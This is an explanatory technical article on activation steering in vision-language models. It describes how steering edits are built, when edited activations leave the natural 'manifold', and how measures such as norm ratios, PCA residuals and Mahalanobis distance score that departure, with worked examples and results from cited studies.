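# Off-manifold effects of activation steering in vision-language models, and what equal task scores show about mechanism

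## How activation steering works in a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Activation steering changes the network's output by editing its activations, the numbers it computes partway through a run, without changing its trained weights. Researchers developed the technique on text-only language models and later applied it to VLMs, both to improve answers (better counting, fewer invented objects in captions) and to test ideas about how a model represents what is in a picture. In either use, an edit can put the network into an "off-manifold" state, an internal state that no real image and prompt would have produced, and the answer may still look fine.

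### From image to visual tokens

Most current VLMs consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into patches and computes a feature vector for each. The connector, usually a small network, converts these into vectors of the size the language model uses. The language model handles the resulting visual tokens much as it handles text tokens, which are vectors for words or pieces of words. *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, by Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, writes the visual tokens for an image x as C(f(x)), where f is the encoder and C the connector. The language model receives this sequence joined to the tokens of the instruction and of the answer so far. It computes a probability for each possible next token, appends one, and repeats until the answer ends. The paper's main experiments use LLaVA, which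 combines the CLIP image encoder, a two-layer connector and Vicuna-1.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell et al., 2026) studies three VLMs that turn a 448 × 448 pixel image into 256 visual tokens, one for each 28 × 28 pixel square. Each token corresponds only loosely to its square, because the encoder mixes information between patches.

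The language model processes all the tokens together through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation, written h. It has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 3,840 in Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 in InternVL2.5 8B. A prompt of 256 visual and 20 text tokens that passes through 30 layers yields 8,280 such vectors, and an experimenter can edit one or all of them. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so an edit to a visual token affects the answer only if attention in later layers carries its effect to that position.

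Some models feed image features into the language model at more than one point. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one visual token, and the model also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the activations of the first three language-model layers. An edit at the input therefore leaves part of the visual signal unchanged. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) shows that how much this matters depends on the model. The experiment recoloured one object in a photograph along only one of the two routes and asked the model for the object's colour. In Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B, recolouring at the input changed 65–74% of the answers, and recolouring at the later layers changed none. In the original DeepStack model, whose design Qwen3-VL borrowed, recolouring at the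 input changed 5% and recolouring at the later layers changed 63%.

### Adding a vector

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector to an activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed v from a single pair of prompts in text-only models. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. With that vector added, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection.

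A single pair carries a good deal of noise, so VLM studies usually average over many, a recipe known as difference-in-means. Take the concept "cat", following the procedure of Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They start from image-editing datasets and keep the cases where the instruction was to remove an object, which gives two versions of a photograph, one with the cat and one without, and little else different. The model processes both versions with the prompt "Describe the image concisely." At a chosen layer they record the activation of the last token, h⁺ for the version with the cat and h⁻ for the other. Over N = 100 pairs the concept vector is

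v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Suppose each activation has only three numbers and there are only two pairs of images. The first pair gives (4, 1, 2) with the cat and (1, 1, 3) without, a difference of (3, 0, −1). The second gives (5, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 0), a difference of (3, 1, 1). The average difference is v = (3, 0.5, 0). Adding v with α = 1 to the activation (1, 2, 2) of a photograph of an empty sofa gives (4, 2.5, 2). The third entry of v is zero because it changed in opposite directions in the two pairs. The second entry is 0.5, but more pairs would shrink it if it had nothing to do with cats. Averaging does not remove changes that occur every time an editing tool erases a cat, including the effect of any smudge the tool leaves behind.

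Deng and colleagues steered six VLMs in this way with α = 1 and had GPT-4o judge whether the concept appeared in the output. At the best layer, it appeared in an average of 59% of cases for objects, 75% for emotions and only 25% for abstract concepts such as justice across the six models.

They also give a theoretical argument for the recipe, following Nora Belrose. If later layers read the concept with a linear function w·h + b that does better than a constant guess, then w must have a positive dot product with the difference between the two means. Adding v therefore raises the readout whichever such w the model uses, and no other direction is guaranteed to do so. The proof assumes a linear readout and establishes only the sign of the effect. It does not show whether h + αv resembles anything the model computes on its own.

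What v represents depends on which two sets of inputs are contrasted to compute it. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), the two sets are altered pictures (a blue banana) and ordinary ones (a yellow banana), and activations are averaged over all token positions, not just the last. A common method for reducing hallucination subtracts activations without the image from activations with it, to try to find a "more visual" direction. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) describes this method in order to criticise it.

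### Removing, rescaling and swapping

Projection removes a direction from an activation. If v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one, then h·v̂ measures how far the activation extends along it, and

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

takes away exactly that much. Subtracting αv would take away the same amount whether or not the activation contained any of the concept. Savietto and colleagues turned projection into a substitution. With a and b as unit vectors for red and blue, they applied h′ = h − (h·a)a + (h·a)b to every visual token, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B described a red rose as blue.

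Other edits use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ is the amount of it present. Multiplying one amount by a factor s gives h′ = h + (s − 1)fᵢdᵢ. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) instead clamps the amount to a fixed value α in text-only models, which gives h′ = h + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ if the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct is kept. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies an SAE to the middle layers of Qwen3-VL and keeps only the k largest amounts for each activation.

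Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another run, usually at the same layer and position: h′ = h_source. Du and colleagues use a graded form on visual features, h′ = h + k(h_source − h), where k = 1 fully replaces the features with those of the other image. *Through the LENS* (2026) interpolates in a similar way, but towards the centre of a cluster of activations. The model did compute a fully patched vector, but for a different input, so the vector may not fit the activations around it.

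Distributed alignment search (DAS) patches only part of an activation and uses training to find that part. The experimenter starts with a hypothesis, say that the model stores an object's colour as a separate variable. They then use training to search for a subspace, a set of directions, where copying only that part of the activation from a run on a blue bus into a run on a red bus changes the answer to "blue" and leaves other answers unchanged. The edit is h′ = h + P(h_source − h), where h is the activation from the red-bus run, h_source is the one from the blue-bus run, and P is the projection onto the subspace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, using gradient descent for the search, and applied it to equality and word-entailment tasks without images. *Addressing divergent representations from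 causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a more general version, in which an invertible function first maps h to new coordinates. Each variable in the hypothesis gets its own block of coordinates, and a leftover block, the behavioural null-space, holds activity that doesn't affect the output. Because the search selects the subspace using the answers that swaps produce, a high success rate is partly a result of the search.

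### Vectors taken from text

The language model inside a VLM was often first trained on text alone. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked whether directions from the text-only model still work after visual training. PaliGemma2-10B, for instance, was built from Gemma-2-9B, and a vector from a given layer of Gemma-2-9B can be used in PaliGemma2-10B unchanged. They first added a direction for "red", taken from an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, to the visual tokens of a yellow-orange image at layer 20. As the steering strength α increased, the probability of "orange" peaked at α = 50, and "red" overtook it above α = 75.

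For the main tests, the researchers wrote a small set of sentences, each with an anchor word that expresses a concept such as counting or spatial relation. Their "mean shift" vector is the average activation of the anchor words minus the average activation of the other words in the same sentences. In PaliGemma2-3B, this vector raised accuracy on spatial-relation questions from the CV-Bench benchmark from 76.0% to 83.3%, or from 114 to 125 correct answers out of 150. The best gain on counting was 3.3 points, or five questions. It came from an SAE vector, although the paper's abstract attributes it to mean shift. The effects varied widely on datasets that were not used to choose the layer and strength. Idefics3-8B improved from 59.8% to 94.0% on counting questions about the simple synthetic scenes of CLEVR, but gained 2.0 points on the related Super-CLEVR.

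The approach requires a VLM built from a text-only language model. It adds a direction derived entirely from text to the activations at image positions. A resulting rise in accuracy is weak evidence that visual tokens ordinarily vary along that direction.

### The choices behind an experiment

Researchers usually choose the layer and strength by search. Gan and colleagues tried six values of α at each of sixteen middle layers and kept the pair with the highest accuracy on 500–600 benchmark questions. The best layer varies by concept and model. Deng and colleagues found that in Gemma 3, emotion vectors worked best in the intermediate layers and vectors for abstract concepts worked best near the end, but the pattern differed in other model families.

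The length of αv relative to the length of h is a better guide to the size of an edit than α alone. For vectors of length one, Gan and colleagues searched α values between 10 and 60 in PaliGemma2 but between 0.2 and 1.2 in Idefics3, whose activations are much smaller on average. Larger edits eventually break the text. When Deng and colleagues raised α from 1 to 5, similarity between output and concept kept rising, but the rate of successful mentions fell sharply for edits in the last layers.

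Steering also requires choosing which tokens to edit. In the spatial-relation test with PaliGemma2-3B, applying the mean-shift vector to text tokens brought accuracy to 83.3%, compared with 78.7% for visual tokens and 81.3% for both. The higher score for text tokens is a little surprising for a task about pictures. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) distinguishes edits to the visual tokens, to the last token and to both, but does not search extensively among these options.

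An edit can also apply only to the prompt or continue through the answer. Gan and colleagues do not edit the output tokens. The usual method for reducing hallucination adds the same vector at every generated token, so a 200-token caption receives 200 edits in each steered layer. *Steer Where It Matters* argues that many of those tokens need no extra visual information, and that steering them causes side effects and unstable output.

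### What a task score measures

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to judge whether an edit helped. Two benchmarks dominate work on object hallucination, in which a model names objects that are not in the image.

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half are about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen under one of three settings: "random", "popular" (objects that are frequent in the dataset) or "adversarial" (objects that tend to occur with those in the image). *Nullu* (2024) uses 500 images with six questions each, which gives 3,000 answers per setting. The metrics are accuracy, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes") and F1, the harmonic mean of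 precision and recall. A model that always answers "yes" would score 50% on accuracy and precision, 100% on recall and 67% on F1.

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), works on free captions. It checks the objects in a caption against human annotations of the photograph and yields two numbers, both better when lower:

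CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

If one caption correctly names a dog and a ball but also names a bench that is not in the image, and another correctly names a cat and a sofa, CHAIR_i is 1/5 and CHAIR_s is 1/2. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) requests a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. A caption that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to include a wrong one, and *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* criticised CHAIR for favouring short captions and for being sensitive to the wording of the instruction.

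Both benchmarks measure only the output text. Deng and colleagues found that subtracting an object's vector made the model mention the object far less often, a success by any behavioural measure. Yet the unnormalised probability of the object's name rose, by factors of 10⁶ to 10⁸ for edits in the deeper layers. They suspect that the model compensates by relying more on the image, and acknowledge that they inferred this from behaviour. Another possibility is that the scores of other words rose more. The captions are consistent with both explanations. For any steered VLM, we therefore need to know where the edited activation lies relative to the activations that real images and prompts produce, and what a good score shows about how the model reached its answer.

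## What it means for an activation to be off the manifold

An activation is off the manifold if it lies away from the region where the model's own, unedited activations lie. The natural distribution is the distribution of activations that the unedited model produces over many images and prompts, at a fixed layer and kind of token position, such as the last token of the prompt. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues call an edited activation divergent if it falls outside the support of this distribution, the set of values that natural inputs can produce. Their definition depends on the intended answer. If an experimenter edits a run to make the model answer "cat", an activation that would be natural for "dog" still counts as divergent, because the edited activation has to lie among those of inputs for which "cat" is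 the answer.

Almost every edit would fail this test if it were taken literally. A model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many prompts and digital images, so it can produce only finitely many activations, and an edited vector will practically never match one of them exactly. Researchers instead have in mind a smooth region around these points, called the activation manifold. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the surface of a sphere does. Activations have thousands of entries, but researchers think they vary in far fewer independent ways and so lie near a thin, often curved surface.

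Researchers must estimate the shape of that surface from a finite sample of activations. A sample of 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each spans at most 999 dimensions around its mean, so even a new natural activation will usually fall slightly outside that span. Being "off the manifold" is therefore a matter of degree, and an activation's distance from the estimated surface is meaningful only when compared with the distances of new natural activations.

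### Movement along the manifold and away from it

Write an edit as h′ = h + δ. At the point h, the manifold has a tangent space, the flat surface that touches it there and fits it best. The edit then splits into two parts:

δ = δ∥ + δ⊥

where δ∥ lies in the tangent space and δ⊥, the off-manifold component, is perpendicular to it. Suppose natural activations have two entries and lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. At h = (1, 0) the circle runs vertically, so the edit δ = (0.3, 0.1) has the part (0, 0.1) along the circle and the part (0.3, 0) away from it. At h = (0, 1) the circle runs horizontally, and the roles of the two parts are reversed. A steering vector that an experimenter adds unchanged to every token can thus run along the manifold at one token and away from it at another.

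The split is exact only for very small edits. Starting at (1, 0), the edits (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.5) are both purely tangential. The first leads to a point 1.005 from the centre, almost on the circle, and the second to a point 1.118 from the centre. The second edit is five times as large but lands more than twenty times as far from the circle. An edit that followed the circle's curve would stay on it, which is why some methods steer along curved paths.

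### Four meanings of "off-manifold"

Researchers use "off the manifold" for several different situations. Suppose natural activations have two entries, each between 1 and 5, that are always nearly equal, as in (1, 1), (3, 3.1) or (5, 4.9).

An edited activation can have an unusual length. The vector (15, 15), for example, points in the same direction as natural activations but is about three times as long as the longest of them. Grant and colleagues mention such edits in patching experiments on language models, which multiplied feature values by up to 15.

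It can have an unusual direction. The vector (−3, 3) is exactly as long as (3, 3), but no natural activation points that way.

An off-manifold activation can combine values that are each normal on their own. In (1, 5), both entries are within their usual range and the vector's length is normal, but the entries never differ this much on natural inputs. The vector's direction is also unusual, so the categories overlap, but checking each entry separately would not reveal the problem. In a VLM, the unusual combination can span several tokens, as when a patched activation does not fit the activations at neighbouring tokens.

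Finally, an unusual input can produce an ordinary activation. A photograph of a blue banana is rare, but if the model encodes little more than "banana", the photograph's activation may fall among those for yellow bananas. In research on adversarial images (pictures altered to fool a network), "off-manifold" often describes the picture, but the activation is off the manifold only if it is also unusual.

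### Why mixing natural activations can leave the manifold

Activation patching might seem safe, because every number it inserts comes from a real run. Grant and colleagues show with a simple proof that this is not enough. Let the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take two of them on its edge:

h_source = c + (r, 0)

h_target = c + (0, r)

Now patch the first coordinate of the source into the target and keep the target's second coordinate. The result is

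h′ = c + (r, r)

and its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 1.41r. Both ingredients were natural, and the mixture is outside the disc. In general, if the source differs from the centre by u and the target by v, the mixture falls outside whenever u₁² + v₂² > r².

Not every patch does this. If natural points fill the disc evenly, about 9.5% of random mixtures fall outside it (exactly 1/2 − 4/π²). Mixtures are more likely to fall off a thinner manifold. If natural points lie only on the circle that bounds the disc, nearly every mixture misses the circle, and half of them land inside it.

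The paper then describes which shapes are safe, meaning that patching any set of coordinates from one point in the shape into another always gives a point in the shape. If the natural activations form a safe shape, we can start from one of them and replace its coordinates one at a time with values from others, and the result is natural at every step. A safe shape therefore contains every combination of the values that occur in each coordinate. Among convex shapes, those without dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes is safe. Real activations would form such a box only if each coordinate could take any value in its range regardless of the others. Patching in rotated coordinates, as in DAS, can also produce unnatural activations unless the box's sides are parallel to the rotated axes.

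### How common divergence is in practice

The proof concerns idealised shapes and exhaustive patching. Grant and colleagues also measured three common interventions, all on text-only models. For mean-difference patching, they repeated an earlier experiment on how Llama-3-8B-Instruct links entities to their attributes, using 100 contexts and four token positions. For SAEs, they passed 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model through an SAE and compared the reconstructions with the originals. For DAS, they compared 1,000 activations with swapped subspaces to 1,000 natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model.

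The researchers mainly measured the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into the other. Two samples of natural activations also differ by chance, so the researchers used the distance between such samples as a baseline. All three interventions exceeded it. In plots of the two directions of greatest variation, natural and edited activations overlap only partly, even for mean-difference patching at layer 10, which the researchers chose because the distance was smallest there.

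The SAE result is perhaps the most awkward for practitioners, because passing an activation through the SAE shifted it even without any steering. An experiment that then changes one of the amounts starts from a displaced point unless it adds the reconstruction error back. The comparison shows that divergence is present but gives little indication of how much it matters. The researchers state that this does not invalidate the methods, and they consider separately whether a divergence is harmless or pernicious.

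### Length and direction

Of the possible departures, length is the easiest to check, and several steering methods rotate activations in order to preserve it. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the assumption behind these methods on seven text-only models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They write an activation x as

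x = r(c·s + √(1 − c²)·v)

Here r is the norm of x, s is the steering vector scaled to length one, and c is the concept score, the cosine of the angle between x and s. The unit vector v is the direction of the part of x perpendicular to s.

To find out whether an activation's direction or length carries a concept, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept such as positive sentiment from an activation. One probe received the full activation, another the activation rescaled to length one, and a third only the length. Across 28 model-dataset pairs, the accuracies of the first two never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points. The length alone gave accuracies between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. These models therefore represent truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity mainly in the activation's direction.

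An activation's length also matters, and steering methods that reach the same concept score can change it by different amounts. Suppose the activation x = (3, 4) has length r = 5 and a score of c = 0.6 along the concept direction s = (1, 0), and we want a score of 0.8. Rotating x without changing its length gives (4, 3). Adding 2.33s gives (5.33, 4), which has the same direction but length 6.67. In general, addition multiplies the length by √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²), where γ is the target score, because it doesn't change the part of x perpendicular to s. An activation that starts with c = 0 becomes 5% longer at γ = 0.3 and 40% longer at γ = 0.7.

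Aparin and Gaintseva found little difference between these two edits at low scores. At high scores, rotation did much more damage to general text prediction and to performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They then varied the length while holding the angle fixed. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, as a multiple of the unsteered model's value. The task columns give the change in the steered behaviour in percentage points.

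| Target score γ | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Task change, original length | Task change, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At γ = 0.7, the longer activation did better in all 70 comparisons, but even with it, perplexity rose 83-fold, which leaves the model hardly usable. The middle rows are more relevant to practice. At γ = 0.5, two edits with the same direction and nearly the same effect on the task differ noticeably in how well the model still predicts text.

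The reason is not settled. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has room for both the new concept and what the token already carried. The architecture may also provide a mechanism. Most current language models rescale an activation to a standard length before a layer processes it, then add the layer's output to the original, unscaled activation. Two edits on the same ray therefore give the next layer the same input and differ only in how much the layer's output counts relative to what is already there. Rotation from c = 0 to γ = 0.7 shrinks the perpendicular part to 71% of its size, so later additions can outweigh it more easily. However, when Aparin and Gaintseva added the same multiple of s to every token in the same study, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference at any strength, which fits poorly with any simple explanation based on length.

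A more natural length also isn't always better. Among last prompt tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of activation length is 8% of the mean, so an activation 20% longer than average is 2.5 standard deviations out. Yet at high scores, that length preserved fluency best. In Gemma-2-9B, where the standard deviation is 53% of the mean, the same length would be unremarkable. Pooling all prompt tokens would make it unremarkable in the Llama model too, because the first token's activation is often far longer than the rest, which raises the standard deviation to 140% of the mean.

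Another of their tests gives a reason not to use damage to the output as a measure of distance from the manifold. They rotated steered activations by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) while keeping length and concept score fixed, and perplexity rose by 22–23%. The rise was 32–43% along directions in which activations naturally vary a lot and 15–21% along random ones, though with n = 2 for each type. Movement along the high-variation directions should stay closer to natural activations, yet it raised perplexity more. A plausible explanation is that it replaces information about the current text with information that would suit a different text.

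### Visual and text tokens

Unlike the models in these text-only experiments, VLMs process both visual and text tokens, which pass through the same layers but occupy different regions. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured the lengths of both kinds of token where they enter the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, visual tokens had a mean length of 40 and text tokens 1.08. In Qwen2.5-VL, the means were 57 and 0.86. The gap was smaller in Kimi-VL (4.78 and 0.85) and GLM-4.1V (4.58 and 0.80), but still more than fivefold. A steering vector of length 5, added at this point in LLaVA-1.5, would be an eighth as long as a typical visual token and more than four times as long as a typical text token.

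Whether the gap lasts through the layers seems to depend on the model. It persisted throughout a LLaVA-style model that Li and colleagues trained. *HiViS* (2025), a paper on speeding up VLMs, describes visual tokens as larger than text tokens in early layers and roughly balanced with them by the last ones. *OScaR* (2026) reports that in some multimodal models, vectors inside attention have similar lengths within each modality but very different lengths between modalities.

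Long vectors also turn more slowly, since an update of a given size changes their direction less. Li and colleagues found that in the four main models, visual and text tokens changed direction from layer to layer at different rates, and the gap was wider where their initial lengths differed more. An exception was Ovis 2.5, which builds visual tokens from a learned vocabulary. Its two rates were nearly the same even though the lengths were 64 and 1.38, so length alone does not determine how the two kinds of token change across layers.

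*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent layer-by-layer evidence on direction. The study trained VLMs of different designs on the same data and projected image and text activations at each layer onto three shared principal components, the directions of greatest variation. Most of the analysis used a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. When visual tokens were part of the input sequence, as in LLaVA, the two modalities formed separate narrow cones in the middle layers and merged by the final ones. In two designs that feed image features into the language model separately at each layer, the modalities stayed apart at every depth. The evidence consists of three-dimensional plots, which can miss separation in the other several hundred dimensions, but any separation they show is real.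 It appears in the middle layers, where many steering experiments also take place.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to overstate the gap. For each visual token, they searched text activations from about three million captions for the ones closest in direction. A GPT-5 judge then decided whether any of the five best matches described that part of the image. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers studied, it accepted 68% of visual tokens, against 24% and 32% for two older methods that compare activations to the model's fixed vocabulary. Visual tokens evidently have meaningful neighbours among text activations, but even the nearest can still be far away, and the comparison used only angles, so it ignored differences in length. The best matches for visual tokens in early layers came from text in the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, so text activations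 from the same layer may be the wrong comparison even when the aim is to compare images with text.

Whether an activation counts as off the manifold therefore depends partly on the reference set, the natural activations against which one judges an edit. Pooling all of them can hide an obvious departure. In Ovis 2.5, entries of the visual vocabulary have a mean length of 64.00 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and entries of the text vocabulary have a mean length of 1.38 with a standard deviation of 0.32. A vector of length 32.7, the average for an equal mixture of the two, would look typical of the pool, but it is 44 standard deviations from the visual mean and 98 from the text mean. The same can happen with direction, since the midpoint between two narrow cones is close to the overall average but may have no natural activations near it.

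The reference set should at least match the edit in layer and type of token. The red-to-blue substitution of Savietto and colleagues altered every visual token, so its reference set should be visual tokens from the same layer. Deng and colleagues took their concept vectors from the last token of a prompt about an image, so their reference set should be last tokens that follow an image. Text-only prompts would miss the visual information that attention has already mixed into those tokens. The choice is harder for Gan and colleagues, whose vectors come from text but are applied to visual tokens in some of the edits. An edited visual token could move closer to the text activations that supplied the vector while moving away from every activation that an image produces. If the claim is that the model handles the edited token as it would handle a real image, the reference set should be visual tokens.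 The set could be narrowed further, to the same question or the same object, but this would leave fewer activations for estimating the shape of the region.

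## How the off-manifold part of an edit is measured

After choosing a reference set, researchers can score an edit in several ways, and the scores often disagree. Some measures use only the length of the edit δ. Others compare the edited activation h′ = h + δ with a sample of natural activations x₁, …, xₙ, or track the edit's effect in later layers. The true manifold is unknown, so none of these measures gives the distance to it, and each depends on an assumption about how natural activations vary.

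### The length of an edit

The simplest measure divides the length of the edit by the length of the activation:

‖δ‖ / ‖h‖

The ratio of the edit's length to the activation's length needs no reference set, and some steering methods fix it in advance. For example, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method for text-only models that scales the vector to a set fraction of each token's length. The ratio ignores the edit's direction, and it assumes that an activation's length indicates how much activations naturally vary. If all natural activations share a constant part of length 100 and differ from one another by about 5, an edit of length 10 scores only 10%, even though it is twice the usual difference.

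*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* reports the average of this ratio for edits to image tokens in Qwen3-VL 8B. The experiment compares two edits that rescale SAE features: one multiplies a task-specific set by 2, and the other multiplies a larger set, which includes the first, by 0.5. The researchers chose the factor of 0.5 so that the two edits' average ratios would match, and they differ by less than 0.001. Doubling a feature adds its contribution to the activation a second time, and halving it removes half of that contribution, so the edits push the features they share in opposite directions even though their average lengths are nearly equal.

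Another option is to express the length in units of natural spread. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of text-only models that call software tools, the researchers project natural activations onto a reference direction and compute

σ = 1.4826 × median |uⱼ − median(u)|

where uⱼ is the projection of the j-th activation. The factor 1.4826 makes σ equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data, and the medians limit the influence of outliers. An edit of strength 2 then has length 2σ. If the steering direction differs from the reference direction, however, σ doesn't show how unusual the edit is along its own direction.

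An average over tokens can also hide how far individual tokens move. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers only some of the tokens that a text-only model generates, and the average displacement of its activations grows with the strength of the edit and the share of tokens steered. In a VLM with 256 visual tokens, moving a quarter of them by 8 gives the same average displacement as moving all of them by 2, but the first edit is much more likely to take individual tokens off the manifold.

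### Comparison with a natural change

An edit often stands in for a change that the model makes on its own, such as the difference between its activations for a photograph with a cat and one without. If h_A and h_B are the activations in the two conditions, at the same layer and token position, the ratio is

‖δ‖ / ‖h_B − h_A‖

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) computed h_B − h_A separately for each prompt and took the median length. Effective steering vectors in two text-only models were 26 and 77 times as long as that median. *MoRFI* (2026) instead uses the difference in mean activation between text-only models that differ in their fine-tuning. Its edits were 1.93 to 4.09 times as long as that difference. The paper attributes the excess to the unit of steering strength, which the researchers had calibrated on a different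 dataset.

The choice of denominator can change an edit's score substantially. In the earlier example of cat photographs, the differences for the two pairs were (3, 0, −1) and (3, 1, 1), with lengths 3.16 and 3.32. Their average, (3, 0.5, 0), is shorter, at 3.04, because changes in opposite directions cancel. The difference is small here, but in vectors with thousands of entries, the parts that cancel can make up most of each change. A difference-in-means vector with α = 1, the strength that Deng and colleagues used in VLMs, always has a score of exactly 1 relative to the shift in means of the pairs that produced it, but its score relative to the individual changes can be far lower.

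This measure assumes that the natural change occurs at the edited layer and token. If the model represents the cat mainly at other tokens, the denominator is small and even a modest edit produces a large ratio. A ratio near 1 does not guarantee a natural result, because an edit of that length can point in any direction.

### The share outside a principal subspace

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which natural activations vary most. Let the columns of U be the first k of these directions, each of length one. The share of the edit's energy, or squared length, that falls outside them is

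‖(I − UUᵀ)δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

This measure assumes that natural activations fill a flat subspace. The share depends only on the direction of the edit, so a vector that lies entirely inside the subspace has a share of zero even if adding it makes an activation ten times too long. Applying the same projection to h′ − μ, where μ is the natural mean, gives the global-PCA residual ‖(I − UUᵀ)(h′ − μ)‖, which also depends on the activation being edited.

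The share of a steering vector's energy that lies in a subspace needs to be compared with the share expected by chance. In d dimensions, a random direction has on average k/d of its energy inside a fixed k-dimensional subspace. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained steering vectors for text-only models and found 1–2% of their energy in the subspace formed by the top 10% of principal directions, where chance would give about 10%. The learned vectors thus avoid the directions of greatest variation. Shih and colleagues found 5.7–13.4% of a steering vector's energy in a 16-dimensional subspace that they had identified as storing a variable. Most of the energy is outside that subspace, but the share inside is 13 to 30 times the 0.45% (16/3,584) expected by chance.

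For multimodal models, *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares the energy of a set of directions in a subspace with that of an equal number of random directions, and reports 2.8 to 13.6 times as much. Such comparisons measure variation, which is different from importance. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* gives an example in which the ideal edit is (c, 1) in half of contexts and (−c, 1) in the other half. For large c, nearly all the energy of the ideal edits is along the first axis, but the best constant vector is (0, 1), which has no energy along that axis.

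### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance gives each direction its own unit of length. With μ as the mean of the natural activations and Σ as their covariance matrix, it is

D(h′) = √((h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ))

*HOLE* (2025), a paper on the shapes that activations form inside networks, proves that this measure equals ordinary distance after rescaling the data so that it varies equally in all directions.

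Suppose natural activations have three uncorrelated entries with standard deviations 10, 2 and 0.1. An edit of length 12 from the mean along the first axis has Mahalanobis distance 12/10 = 1.2, which is within the range in which activations ordinarily vary. An edit of length 1 from the mean along the third axis has Mahalanobis distance 1/0.1 = 10, which is far outside that range, even though the edit is one-twelfth as long.

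Whether a distance is unusual depends on the dimension d. Natural activations typically lie about √d from their own mean, which is 1.7 in this example and 64 for activations with 4,096 entries. A distance of 10 is therefore extreme here but would be remarkably low in a full-sized model.

With no more activations than entries, Σ also has no inverse, so researchers have to modify the formula. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, compute the distance from the first 200 principal directions of text-only models and treat everything outside them as if it had the variance of the 200th:

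D² = Σⱼ zⱼ²/λⱼ + ‖r‖²/λ₂₀₀

Here zⱼ is the coordinate of h′ − μ along direction j, λⱼ is the natural variance along that direction, and r is the part of h′ − μ outside all 200 directions. Variance along each of the remaining directions is normally less than λ₂₀₀, so the formula understates how unusual a departure along them is.

Mahalanobis distance treats natural activations as a single ellipsoidal cloud, densest at the centre. Suppose they are instead spread evenly around a circle of radius 10 centred on the origin. The origin is their mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0. Its global-PCA residual is also 0, because the points vary in both directions of the plane and PCA keeps both. Yet the origin is 10 away from every natural point. The table compares the origin with the point (12, 0), assuming the sample covers the circle densely.

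| Measure | A natural point | Centre (0, 0) | Point (12, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.41 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Global-PCA residual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to nearest natural point | 0 | 10 | 2 |
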